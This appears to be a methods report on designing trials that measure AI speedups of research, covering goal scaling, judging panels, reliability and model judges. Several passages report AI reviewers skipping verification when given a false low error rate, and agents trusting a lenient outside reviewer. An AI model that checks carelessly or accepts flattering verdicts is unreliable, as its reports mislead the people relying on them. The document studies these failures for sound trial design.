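The square root is the standard deviation of Σwx if each goal's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the scores on any two goals correlate at ρ. Dividing by it puts a task with two goals and a task with five on the same scale, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The participant's 59.1 is therefore about nine-tenths of a standard deviation better than expected.

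The weights matter here, as they do for milestones. If the first goal counts three times as much as each of the others, T rises to 60.3. If the third goal does instead, T falls to 55.1. The weights therefore belong in the task statement.

The T score is a poor completion endpoint because a good score on one goal can make up for failure on another. Scores of +2, +1 and −2 give a T of 54.6, which is better than expected, even if the −2 means that the code doesn't run. A trial that measures time should count the task as finished when every goal in the core scope has reached at least 0. T is more useful in a trial that gives everyone the same amount of time and grades the work.

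### Evidence on goal attainment scaling

A blinded assessor works only from the written levels and the patient, and may score the goals very differently from someone who knows the case. Bovend'Eerdt, Dawes and colleagues (2011), in *Agreement between Two Different Scoring Procedures for Goal Attainment Scaling is Low*, tested this on 112 goals from 29 patients, 27 of whom had had a stroke. The patients' therapists attended a one-hour workshop on setting goals, wrote the goals with the patients and scored them six weeks later. An independent assessor who didn't know which trial arm the patient was in scored the same goals within 24 hours of the therapist.

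The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.478. For 95% of patients, the therapist's T would fall between about 26 points below the assessor's and 23 points above it. For a patient with four equally weighted goals, a gap of 24.5 points equals moving every goal by 1.7 levels on a five-level scale.

Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues call this agreement poor, although the bands they cite label anything from 0.4 to 0.75 fair to good. "Poor" is the better description, because their coefficient describes the average of two people's scores. Many trials would use one person's score, for which the coefficient is about 0.31. Earlier studies had reported good agreement between raters, but Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues believed theirs was the first to compare two ways of scoring. With 29 patients, their estimate is imprecise.

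Neither the therapists nor the assessors scored consistently higher. Such disagreement adds noise without favouring an arm, so a trial needs more tasks to detect the same effect.

Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues think the main cause was that the assessors had less information. The assessors had met each patient only once before, couldn't safely watch some of them climb stairs or make a hot drink, and had to rely on what patients told them. This should matter less in research, since an assessor can run the code and read the write-up. The other cause they suggest is that whoever writes a goal remembers things the text leaves out, and this applies fully to research. A researcher who writes "works on new prompts" knows whether that includes prompts in other languages, but the assessor doesn't.

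Even trained clinicians often write vague goals. In a trial of 456 patients described by Gaasterland and colleagues, investigators found that only 40.3% of the goals trained clinicians had written were about everyday function and clear enough to score. A round of refinement raised this to 46.8%. To reduce this problem in research tasks, the second expert and one other person could score two or three invented submissions using only the written levels, and the researcher would rewrite any level on which they disagreed. Including numbers in the levels helps, as does naming the file or command that the assessor should check. *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* reports a clinical trial that followed a similar order, in which each patient set a goal before randomization and the staff examined its scale for objectivity, precision and clarity.

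*Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* also mentions the criticism that goals can be too easy. Researchers who write the levels for their own work have a reason to make them easy. Because they write the levels before randomization, easy goals don't directly favour either arm, but if nearly everyone scores +2, the trial can't show any difference in quality. In a timed trial, easy goals also lower the standard for finishing, and AI tools may look best when that standard is low.

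The second expert can catch many of these goals by imagining ten competent researchers doing the task without AI. The T formula works as intended if about four of them would score 0, five would score −1 or +1, and one would score −2 or +2. If the expert thinks eight would reach +1, the levels are too easy. An expert's guess may be wrong too, so a pilot is better if there is time for one.

The gaps between levels also vary. *Exploring Goal Attainment Scaling Among Occupational Therapy Students* recommends roughly equal intervals, along with concrete, observable descriptions and peer review of the goals. In the refusal study, the first goal's levels are 20 percentage points apart, but raising the cut in refusals from 70% to 90% may take several times as long as raising it from 30% to 50%. A difference of 5 points in T therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours. Reporting how many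 tasks in each arm reached 0 on every goal, alongside the average T, would make the result easier to interpret.

Gaasterland and colleagues reviewed 58 articles and found too little good evidence to judge whether the scores measure what matters to patients. The scores correlated significantly with other measures in 14 of the 18 studies that compared them, but none of the 18 had stated beforehand what correlation to expect.

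Published trials also leave out details that readers need. Logan, Jegatheesan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 38 trials in *Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure for randomised controlled trials*. Of these, 87% didn't report any process for calibrating or reviewing the goals, 45% didn't explain how the goals were scored, and more than three-quarters didn't describe the training. Cheema, Dunn and colleagues (2024) examined 21 trials in which caregivers helped to set the goals, in *A systematic review of goal attainment scaling implementation practices by caregivers*. Only six gave the total number of goals, and three reported training the raters. Some of these trials may have taken the steps without reporting them. In a research trial, the omissions are easy to fix because the locked statements already exist and the experimenters can publish them with the scores.

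### Guidance for trials of AI assistance

The 2026 guidance on AI trials is mostly general, but it still bears on how to write the statement.

*Principles and Guidelines* asks for a single primary outcome, which can be a composite if the designer justifies the weights and registers them in advance. T could serve as that composite in a trial that grades quality. The designer should also register the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Anyone who changes the primary outcome after seeing data should report results for both the original and the new one. For graded work, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the order and setting a minimum intraclass correlation, such as 0.70. Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues' assessors wouldn't have met that minimum.

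It also recommends piloting the whole protocol on people who won't take part in the trial, and asking some of them to think aloud as they read the instructions. This would reveal whether someone new to the task statement is unsure what counts as a "rival explanation". The pilot should also show whether most people score at the top or bottom of the scale, and the designer should report what changed as a result.

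Some of the recommendations would be very hard to follow in research. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims and planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at that threshold takes about 166 tasks in each arm. At 40 hours per task, that is more than 13,000 hours. Forecasts that explained half of the variation between tasks would halve the hours needed, but the total would still be far more than most organisations could manage. A smaller trial can be worth running, but its designer should register it as exploratory and report the width of the interval around the speedup.

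Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed preferred to use several outcome measures, each covering a different aspect of performance, and to measure the steps within a long task. A trial can do both and still have a single primary outcome, as long as the designer chooses that outcome before seeing any data.

The practitioners also worried that a trial has to restrict the routes people can take in order to study anything. One said that finding no benefit on one route doesn't rule out a benefit on the others. The refusal study has this limitation because its core scope requires evidence from removing components. A tool that mainly helped researchers learn from a model's written reasoning would look less useful in that study than it is. The same practitioner suggested that, before the trial starts, researchers ask domain experts and the people who will use the results how well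 the tasks represent the real activity.

Another suggestion was to use AI agents as pilot participants, which could expose loopholes in a task cheaply. A designer could give an agent the draft statement and ask it to meet every finish condition with as little work as possible. If the agent gets to 0 on all three goals without a believable explanation, the statement needs revision. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently from people, so a statement that passes this test could still confuse a human participant.

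Shared libraries of tasks could spread the work of all this checking. *Outcome strategies for clinical trials in Neuropaediatric rare diseases* recommends a similar inventory of goals for goal attainment scaling, used together with training and an electronic platform. A task library might, for instance, contain tested wording for the levels of a reproducibility goal, which many research tasks could share. Paskov and colleagues note the risk that researchers will converge on what is easy to measure.

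Medicine also has standards for what a trial should disclose. SPIRIT lists what a protocol should contain before a trial starts, and CONSORT is a checklist for reporting the results. Both have extensions for medical AI. Under SPIRIT-AI, a protocol should state the system's intended use, its input data, how people interact with it and how the experimenters will handle updates. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including which version of the algorithm the trial used. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that the medical standards assume the treatment stays the same, while AI tools change quickly.

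AI tools can change during tasks that run for weeks. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed the same model starting to refuse many more requests. If that happened during the refusal study, where participants handle harmful requests all day, the AI arm would slow down for a reason unrelated to how well AI supports research. The trial's protocol should therefore name the AI tools and versions, fix them where the provider allows it, and set out what happens if they change. Another interviewee complained that the reports AI companies publish on their models often don't state whether participants had a day or a week. Publishing the locked statements and the log of departures would provide that kind of information for each task.

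### Locked plans and exploratory research

Researchers often find out what to ask only after they have started, but a locked statement holds them to what they thought on the first day. If someone discovers on the second day that the model refuses because of a short instruction in its prompt, the statement still requires them to trace components for another week, which no sensible researcher would do. AI's main benefit may be helping people discover sooner that they are asking the wrong question, and a trial that fixes the question would not measure that benefit. Such a trial would also tend to include projects with a predictable course, and AI's effect on those may be larger or smaller than on other projects.

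Locking the finish conditions restricts what the trial times, but the researcher can still change course. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for recording departures and clearly separating planned from exploratory analyses, so a change of direction becomes part of the data. Designers can also list discoveries that end the task early, just as they can list reasons for abandoning work. Without a lock, participants would choose their own finish conditions after learning their arm, and the ratio of hours would no longer measure a speedup for the same work.

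Starting a trial from a locked question limits what it can claim. Suppose a project takes 16 hours to find a good question and 32 hours to answer it, and AI cuts the answering time to 20 hours. The trial would report a speedup of 32 / 20 = 1.6. If AI doesn't help to find questions, the speedup for the whole project is 48 / 36, or about 1.3. If AI also cuts the time to find a question to 4 hours, the speedup is 48 / 24 = 2.0. The trial can't distinguish these cases, so its report should describe 1.6 as the speedup on questions that researchers had already formed.

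A designer who wants to measure how AI affects both choosing a question and answering it can randomize twice. The first coin flip decides whether a researcher may use AI during a fixed period of exploration, say two days, and blinded judges grade the resulting question. The researcher then writes a full task statement, a second expert checks it, and the experimenters lock it. A second coin flip decides whether the researcher may use AI to answer the question. The second comparison is fair even if AI changed which questions people chose, because the second flip spreads those questions across both arms. The drawbacks are that the design splits the tasks into four groups and needs judges for the questions as well as the answers.

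## Having experts decide when the work is finished

A locked statement fixes the finish conditions, but someone still has to decide whether a submission meets them. A program can check a few of these conditions, such as whether refusals on the held-out prompts fell by half. Deciding whether an experiment really tested a rival explanation takes judgement. That judgement can come from the participant, from an outside reviewer who needs the result, or from a panel of experts who don't know which arm the work came from.

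### When the participant decides

Letting participants stop when they are satisfied costs nothing and involves no waiting, and participants know their own work best. METR's 2025 trial used this approach for the first part of each task. However, an AI tool can change how carefully people check their work before they stop.

Lijo (2026) models this choice in *Counting the Bandages*. An AI tool produces a draft that contains a serious defect with probability q, and a worker checks it for V minutes. If there is a defect, the worker's chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing a defect takes R minutes. A missed defect takes up c minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

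A sensible worker keeps checking for as long as the next minute is likely to save more than a minute later. After V minutes, the chance that the next minute turns up a defect is about (q/κ)e^(−V/κ), and each defect found saves c − R. The worker should therefore stop when q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ = 1, which gives

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is below q†, the draft isn't worth checking. If q is above it, the share of drafts that still contain a defect after checking is q†, however good the AI is. A better AI then saves the worker time without making the finished work more accurate.

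Suppose finding a defect in an AI-written analysis takes 30 minutes on average, repairing it takes an hour, and a colleague loses 26 hours if it is missed. Then, in minutes, q† is 30 / (1,560 − 60), or 2%. If a fifth of drafts have a defect, the researcher should check for 30 × ln(0.20/0.02), or 69 minutes. A researcher who overtrusts the tool by a factor of m believes the defect rate is q/m and stops checking sooner.

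| Believed defect rate | Checking time | Finished work with a defect | Time saved on the clock | Extra cost later | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 69 min | 2% | – | – | – |
| 10% (m = 2) | 48 min | 4% | 22 min | 31 min | 9 min |
| 6.7% (m = 3) | 36 min | 6% | 35 min | 62 min | 27 min |

The time saved includes repairs that the researcher no longer makes. Lijo proves that the overall loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, provided that q is more than m times q†, which ensures that the over-trusting researcher still does some checking. The formula also works for too little trust, and a researcher who overestimates the defect rate by a factor of three loses only 13 minutes.

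When participants in a trial decide when they are done, trusting the AI too much raises the speedup. If the task takes 300 minutes without AI and 180 minutes for a researcher who trusts the AI the right amount, the speedup is 1.67. A researcher who trusts it three times too much finishes in 145 minutes, for a speedup of 2.07, but produces worse work.

Trial participants may also have little reason to care about c, since they won't build on the result themselves. If the researcher in the example acts as though a missed defect wastes 210 minutes instead of 1,560, q† rises to 20% and they don't check at all.

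The model is simple, allowing at most one serious defect per draft and no false alarms. The exact formula depends on the shape of the search curve, but for any curve, more trust means less checking and at least as many missed defects. The formula compares an over-trusting AI user with a well-calibrated one, so it doesn't show whether the over-trusting user does worse than someone without AI.

Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. Claude checked short financial briefs, some with a planted wrong figure, and could look up the original figures. When Lijo's prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figures got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, Claude looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. The reviewers nearly always checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a graded response. A warning to treat the stated rate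 as unverified barely helped, so a designer shouldn't count on a reminder to be careful.

The closest evidence on people comes from an earlier experiment with business consultants, which Lijo re-analyses. On a task the experimenters had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, the control group took 37.7 minutes and was right 84.5% of the time. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They may have trusted the AI too much, or checked little because nothing was at stake.

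Lijo's remedy is to have people audit the finished work from both arms without knowing which arm it came from, and to report the extra defects alongside the time saved. Dividing the time saved by the number of extra defects gives the break-even time for correcting one. The consultants saved 11.5 minutes and made 0.245 more errors per task, so the tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. Such an audit would be useful in a research trial no matter who decides when the work is finished.

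### A reviewer who needs the result

A research trial can leave the decision to someone who will rely on the work, as a software maintainer does, such as a colleague who plans to build on the refusal study or the team that will run the evaluation. They have a reason to check the work because they will have to deal with any defects they miss.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* is a good example of this approach, although AI agents did all the work. The agents' questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model's new data differ from its old data. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' versions as if reviewing for such a conference. They gave the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their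 own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could see exactly where the agents went wrong. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". But the reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

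The reviewers knew, however, that AI had written the papers, and each had already worked out their own answer to the question. Either could have made them harsher. The papers were bad enough that this probably didn't change the verdict, but bias could matter more in a trial, where the two arms' work may be much closer in quality. A reviewer who knows which arm the work came from and distrusts AI will send more work back to the AI arm, which lengthens its completion times. A reviewer who is impatient for the result may approve work from both arms too readily.

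A designer can limit these problems by hiding from the reviewer which arm each task came from and having the same reviewer judge tasks from both arms. But each verdict still depends on one person's opinion.

### How well experts agree

Experts often disagree about the quality of research. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one.

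| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2021 the committees agreed on 77% of papers. Committees deciding at random would have agreed on 65%, because both reject most papers, so the real committees got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, an analysis of a stroke-prevention trial, notes that some references recommend 80% as the minimum acceptable agreement between assessors. The committees came close to that minimum largely because chance agreement was already high.

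Many disagreements were over borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers involved, reviewers said in 48% of answers that the paper could have gone either way, and in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision. But for 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions, so unanimity in a small panel is weak evidence that its decision is right.

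A trial designer needs to know the reliability of a single judge, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pieces of work rather than from the judge. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 journal manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34. For grant applications, several of the studies in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* found values between 0.19 and 0.23, though one that modelled the review process in more detail found 0.80.

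Some researchers think these figures are too pessimistic. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially on which papers to accept, but not on which to reject, and argues that the usual statistic understates agreement.

If one judge has reliability r, the average of k independent judges has reliability

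r / (r + (1 − r)/k),

because averaging keeps what the judges share and divides their individual noise by k. With r = 0.3, five judges reach 0.68 and six reach 0.72. A designer who wants to exceed 0.7, the sort of minimum that *Principles and Guidelines* suggests, therefore needs six.

The NeurIPS results fit this figure. If each committee had three reviewers, a correlation of 0.59 between the committees implies a reliability of about 0.32 for one reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model in which about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, after correcting for reviewers who mark high or low. That would make one reviewer's reliability about 0.5, but the averages of three such reviewers should then correlate at about 0.75, and they observed 0.55. It is safer to plan on a reliability of 0.3.

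Averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. If all six are too easily impressed by fluent prose, they will agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point that two committees accepting papers by their number of references would make perfectly consistent but worthless decisions.

These figures come from judging whether research is good, which includes taste in topics and ideas. Judging whether a piece of work is finished should be easier, because it mostly requires recognizing work that falls short. The conference data give some support for this, since reviewers did worst at picking out the very best papers. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on three. Cortes and Lawrence found that scores correlated significantly with later citations among papers rejected in 2014, but not among accepted ones. They conclude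 that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Narrow questions also help. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* describes a large stroke trial in which assessors rated the likely cause of each event on a five-point scale, and agreed much better once the researchers merged the points into two categories. Judging each condition as "finished" or "not finished" should therefore be more reliable than giving it a mark out of five. If this raised a judge's reliability to 0.5, three judges would be enough.

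### What to ask the judges

Judges could call the work finished when it meets a rubric, when further work would yield no new findings, or when they would build on the result themselves, but each of these criteria can lead to a wrong decision.

A rubric is the easiest test to apply, and AI makes it the easiest to pass without doing good research. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Claw*, used a rubric to evaluate a workspace that organizes an AI coding agent's work. They gave the agent open-ended medical research tasks, with and without the workspace, and counted how many of 21 good practices each result included, such as cross-validation or a limitations section. The agent scored 95% with the workspace and 87% without it, but there was only one run per task, so the difference could be chance. All of the measured advantage came from adding a limitations section, a subgroup analysis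 and real citations.

Song and colleagues say that the count measures coverage, not correctness, because a study could include all 21 items and still reach a false conclusion. In a trial, a participant could paste the rubric into an assistant and ask it to supply whatever was missing. A rubric for a completion endpoint therefore needs items that the participant can meet only by being right. For example, "the experimenters got the same held-out result" is a stronger item than "the write-up reports held-out results."

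Many researchers consider work finished when doing more would find nothing new, but that judgment depends on who makes it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agent working on changes in data tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline and never changed its basic approach. By its own standard there was nothing more to find, but the question was still open when it ran out of ideas.

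AI can also prolong the work, because an assistant can always produce one more small finding, and a participant who waits for these to stop may never finish. It is better to ask the judge to name the most informative experiment still missing from the core scope and say whether it would probably change the conclusion. If the judge can't name one, the work is finished. Limiting the question to the core scope stops judges from asking for a second model or a larger dataset that nobody planned.

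Asking experts whether they would build on a result is the closest thing in research to a maintainer's decision to merge a code change. The question makes them think about consequences and can reveal faults that a rubric doesn't cover. But their answers depend on whether the work is interesting as well as whether it is finished. A careful test showing that a fine-tuning method doesn't work may be finished even though few people would build on it. A better question is "If you needed the answer to this research question, would you rely on this work without redoing it?"

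For the refusal study, the judges could vote on each condition in the locked statement and then answer the question about relying on the result. Only the votes on the conditions would decide whether the task is finished, because the participant knew those conditions from the start. A "no" to the question about relying on the result would still be recorded. If "no" were much more common in the AI arm, the conditions would probably be missing something.

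### Borrowing the clinical endpoint committee

Researchers running medical trials have long had to decide whether a patient with an unclear record really had an event such as a heart attack. Many use an endpoint committee, a group of experts who review the evidence and classify each case.

The committee starts by writing its rules. In the protocol of a heart-failure trial, *Assessment of clinical effect and treatment quality of immediate-release carvedilol-IR*, the committee sets the minimum data it needs and the steps for classifying an event when the trial starts. In *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications*, a trial of drugs given at the end of anaesthesia, the committee follows written instructions for referring uncertain cases and makes its decisions independently of the people running the trial. In *CHARITY*, a trial of a heart disease drug, committee members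 practise on test cases before they start.

Members then usually judge each case independently. Under the protocol for *The effect of SENATOR*, a trial of software that reviews older patients' medicines, an algorithm sets how many more reviewers a case needs, up to five, based on how well the first judgements agree. Committees resolve disagreements in different ways. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers try to agree, and the chair decides if they can't. In *Fixation using alternative implants for the treatment of hip fractures (FAITH)*, the members hold a conference call and may vote if they still disagree.

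A research trial can adapt this as follows:

1. Before the first submission, the judges agree on a charter. It lists what a submission must contain, what each condition means and who breaks ties.
2. The judges practise on invented submissions, including a fluent one that should fail and a clumsy one that should pass. Where they disagree, they rewrite the charter.
3. A member of staff removes anything that identifies the participant or the arm.
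4. Two judges vote on each condition, "met" or "not met", without talking to each other.
5. If they disagree, a third judge votes and the majority decides.
6. Staff send about a tenth of the submissions back under new labels, to see whether the same judges give the same verdict. The stroke-prevention trial lacked this check, and its investigators list that as a limitation.

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, explain why extra votes help. If each judge wrongly accepts 10% of unfinished work and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three wrongly accepts 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, three are no better than one. Kahan and colleagues conclude that more than three assessors generally bring little benefit. This doesn't contradict the need for six judges to grade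 quality, because their conclusion concerns yes-or-no medical outcomes, which assessors usually judge more accurately than reviewers judge research.

Judges' mistakes shrink the measured difference between the arms when they are equally common in both. If φ is the share of unfinished work that judges accept and θ is the share of finished work that they reject, the measured difference in completion rates is the true difference times (1 − φ − θ). When the true difference is 20 percentage points and both error rates are 15%, the measured difference is 14 points.

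Mistakes that differ between the arms are worse because they can make equal arms look different. Suppose that half the tasks in each arm are finished and that judges wrongly reject 5% of finished work. They also wrongly accept 5% of the unfinished work from the arm without AI, but 25% from the AI arm because it reads better. The measured completion rates are then 50% without AI and 60% with it, although the arms did equally well.

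Kahan and colleagues also compare local assessors, who know the patient, with central ones, who see only the file. They find that one local and two central assessors do well in a range of situations when nobody knows which group is more accurate. The equivalent in a research trial is one reviewer who needs the result and two judges with no connection to the project, provided that none of them knows which arm the work came from. Kahan and colleagues also warn against letting the central assessors see only the cases a local assessor has already classed as events. The panel in a research trial should therefore judge every submission, including those the first reviewer would reject.

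Unlike a clinical panel, a research panel can send work back, and easy resubmission favours the AI arm just as easy reruns do in a fixed-score trial. If a panel wrongly accepts unfinished work 10% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a participant who submits the same unfinished work four times has a 34% chance of having it accepted. The charter should allow only one or two resubmissions, and the judges should return each rejected submission with a list of the conditions it failed. The clock then resumes while the participant works on those conditions.

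A panel may not always be worth having. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports a pooled analysis of 14 trials in which the estimated effect of treatment barely depended on whether local investigators or a central committee had classified the outcomes. The ratio between the two estimates was 1.02 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.10). But strokes have fairly clear definitions, and doctors had years of training in recognizing them. Judging whether someone has adequately tested a rival explanation is much more subjective, so the case for a panel is stronger for research tasks. A designer could test whether a panel is worthwhile by comparing its verdicts with a single reviewer's in a pilot.

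### Judges who can recognize AI writing

Hiding the arm is harder when the evidence is a piece of writing. A limited search in October 2026 found no study that measured how often AI writing style reveals the arm to judges of research. Medical trials have a similar problem. In *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, a trial of faster tests for heart attacks, the committee is officially blinded, but according to the protocol, members can work out the assigned group from the medical record in most cases.

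The AI-written papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* suggest how many signs of AI use an expert might notice. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", even after the experimenters had asked the agents for a more readable version. The two papers cited 36 and 16 sources, while the human papers on the same questions cited 69 and 52. One had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15. Human researchers working with AI would edit out many of these differences, but probably not all of them.

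Several measures can help:

- Participants in both arms fill in the same short form, with a fixed space for the claim, the numbers and the evidence for each condition.
- Judges see the results of rerunning the code before they read any prose.
- Judges who can't avoid knowing the arm can still be kept from knowing who the participant is. The surgeons in the hip-fracture trial see on the x-rays which implant a patient has, but not the name of the hospital.

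An editor could also rewrite every submission in the same style, but this could hide unclear writing or introduce mistakes. If the editor is a language model, the write-ups from the arm without AI would also be AI-assisted.

After each verdict, the judges should guess which arm the submission came from. With 40 submissions split evenly between the arms, guessing at random would give between 14 and 26 correct answers about 96% of the time. If the judges get 33 right, blinding has failed, and the report should say so. A high score could also mean that the AI arm's work really is better or worse, because judges may guess from quality. Asking them what they based their guesses on helps to distinguish these explanations.

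Blinding the raters doesn't fix a comparison that was already unfair. Song and colleagues also tested their workspace with seven PhD researchers in AI, who used it for three stages of research: developing an idea, running an experiment and writing a paper. Blind raters scored the output of each stage from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each. The rubric for experiments, for example, covered the setup, the correctness of the analysis and the interpretation. The workspace had higher average scores and shorter times than general AI chatbots or no AI.

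But the researchers recorded times during the work only for tasks done in the workspace. For both comparison conditions, participants reported from memory how long tasks from the past month had taken, in broad ranges of hours, days or weeks. People misremember their own speed, as the developers in METR's trial did. The participants also had three weeks to get used to the workspace. The study didn't randomly assign them to conditions, and its timing left out how long models took to run.

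The sample was also tiny, with only seven people. At that size, the test Song and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.016, or 0.047 after correcting for three comparisons. They report exactly 0.047 for every significant difference from the workspace. Only one of the six comparisons of output quality was significant. Song and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it is most useful to a trial designer as a source of rubrics.

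### Delay and cost

Participants can decide immediately that their work is finished, while a panel may take days. Authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS on 28 May 2021 first saw reviews on 3 August. Researchers running a trial can make the wait much shorter by booking judges in advance and promising a verdict within, say, two working days. The wait shouldn't count towards the time spent on the task, and it didn't in METR's trial. But a participant who gets work back after a week will need time to remember it, and that time does count.

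A designer can also remove the delay by saving copies of the work every few hours, as they might do to measure how long participants take to reach several levels of quality. Participants keep working until they believe they are done. The judges later see the copies in random order, and the finish time is that of the earliest copy they accept, as long as they also accept the next one. Requiring two acceptances in a row makes it less likely that a single mistaken acceptance sets the finish time. Judges have to check many more copies this way, so the method suits finish conditions that take minutes to check.

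Expert judging can take a lot of time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* studied only two papers because reviewing each one in depth took days. Suppose a trial has 24 tasks of 40 hours each and a judge needs four hours per submission. Two judges for every task, with a third for the quarter of tasks on which they disagree, would take 216 hours, compared with 960 hours of research. Six judges for every task would take 576 hours.

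Using too few judges can still take more hours than it saves. When a trial grades quality, the number of tasks it needs is inversely proportional to the reliability of the grades. A single judge has a reliability of 0.3 and six have 0.72, so a trial with one judge per task needs 2.4 times as many tasks as a trial with six. Including the judging, each task takes 44 hours with one judge and 64 with six, so the one-judge trial takes about 106 hours for every 64 in the six-judge trial. A trial with three judges, which has a reliability of 0.56, takes about 67. Most of the saving comes from the second and third judges, and adding more hardly changes the total.

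### Language models as judges

A language model could judge a submission in minutes at little cost. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* could use their own reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and three outside AI tools, two of them free and one worth $60 a review. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews raised many of the human experts' complaints, including that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing would work.

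This looks promising, but the experimenters point out that they can't tell how accurate the reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewer was milder than the experts, mostly returning a "Weak Reject" for work the experts rejected outright. It listed the serious faults among many minor ones, as if they mattered equally. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this too much weight.

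Participants with AI could make the same mistake by asking several models whether their work is finished and believing the most favorable answer. So a model's opinion shouldn't count towards the endpoint if the participant sought it.

Model judges can also be swayed by what they are told about the work, as Lijo's reviewers were by the false error rate. Lijo cites two other 2026 studies. In one, model judges stuck close to earlier scores even when told to disregard them. In the other, on code review, removing misleading background information restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning them about it did not. Staff should therefore remove the participant's own assessment from a submission before a model sees it. A model might also prefer text that resembles its own writing, which would favour the AI arm, but none of these studies tests for that when models judge research.

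Before using a model judge, a designer should test it on equal numbers of submissions known to be finished and unfinished. Suppose it accepts 18 of 20 finished pieces and 6 of 20 unfinished ones. Then it wrongly rejects 10% of finished work (θ) and wrongly accepts 30% of unfinished work (φ). By the formula for equal error rates in both arms, a true difference of 20 points would shrink to 12. Both the finished and the unfinished submissions should include AI-assisted and unassisted work, since an error rate that differs between the two would bias the trial.

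For now, a model is better suited to preparing a submission for the human judges than to voting on it. It can rerun the code, compare each number in the write-up with the output and list the conditions for which it finds no evidence. The judges can then spend their four hours on whether the evidence supports the claim. To treat both arms alike, the experimenters should run the same model with the same instructions on every submission.

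## What to do when AI changes the scope of a task

Judges can check whether a submission meets the locked statement, but researchers often end up doing a different project from the one they wrote down. If AI makes such changes more common, the two arms will do different work after randomization, and their hours will no longer be comparable. Forbidding changes would make the trial unlike real research, so the designer needs a way to record them and a rule, set in advance, for how to count them.

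### Four kinds of scope change

The kinds of change affect the measured time differently:

- **More work on the same question.** In the refusal study, the researcher traces refusals in the supplied model and then repeats the analysis on two other models. The hours go up, and if this happens mostly in the AI arm, the tool looks slower than it is.
- **A different method.** In the evaluation build, the researcher planned to write 50 items by hand but writes a program that generates them and then checks each one. The hours may fall a lot, but the items still have to pass the same checks.
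- **A different question.** In the fine-tuning experiment, the researcher notices that the trained copies now disagree with true statements as well as false ones, and starts studying why. The original question may never get an answer, so it has no finishing time.
- **Early abandonment.** Also in the fine-tuning experiment, an assistant trains one trial copy on the first afternoon, the copy agrees with false statements as often as before, and the researcher drops the task. If the analysis leaves the task out, the AI arm loses one of its harder tasks. If the analysis counts it as finished, the AI arm gains a very short time.

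A change of method is mostly harmless. The task statement leaves the method open wherever it can, and finding a quicker method is one of the ways AI speeds people up. A new method is a problem only when it can't produce the evidence the finish conditions require. In the refusal study, for example, this would happen if someone read the model's written reasoning and never removed a component.

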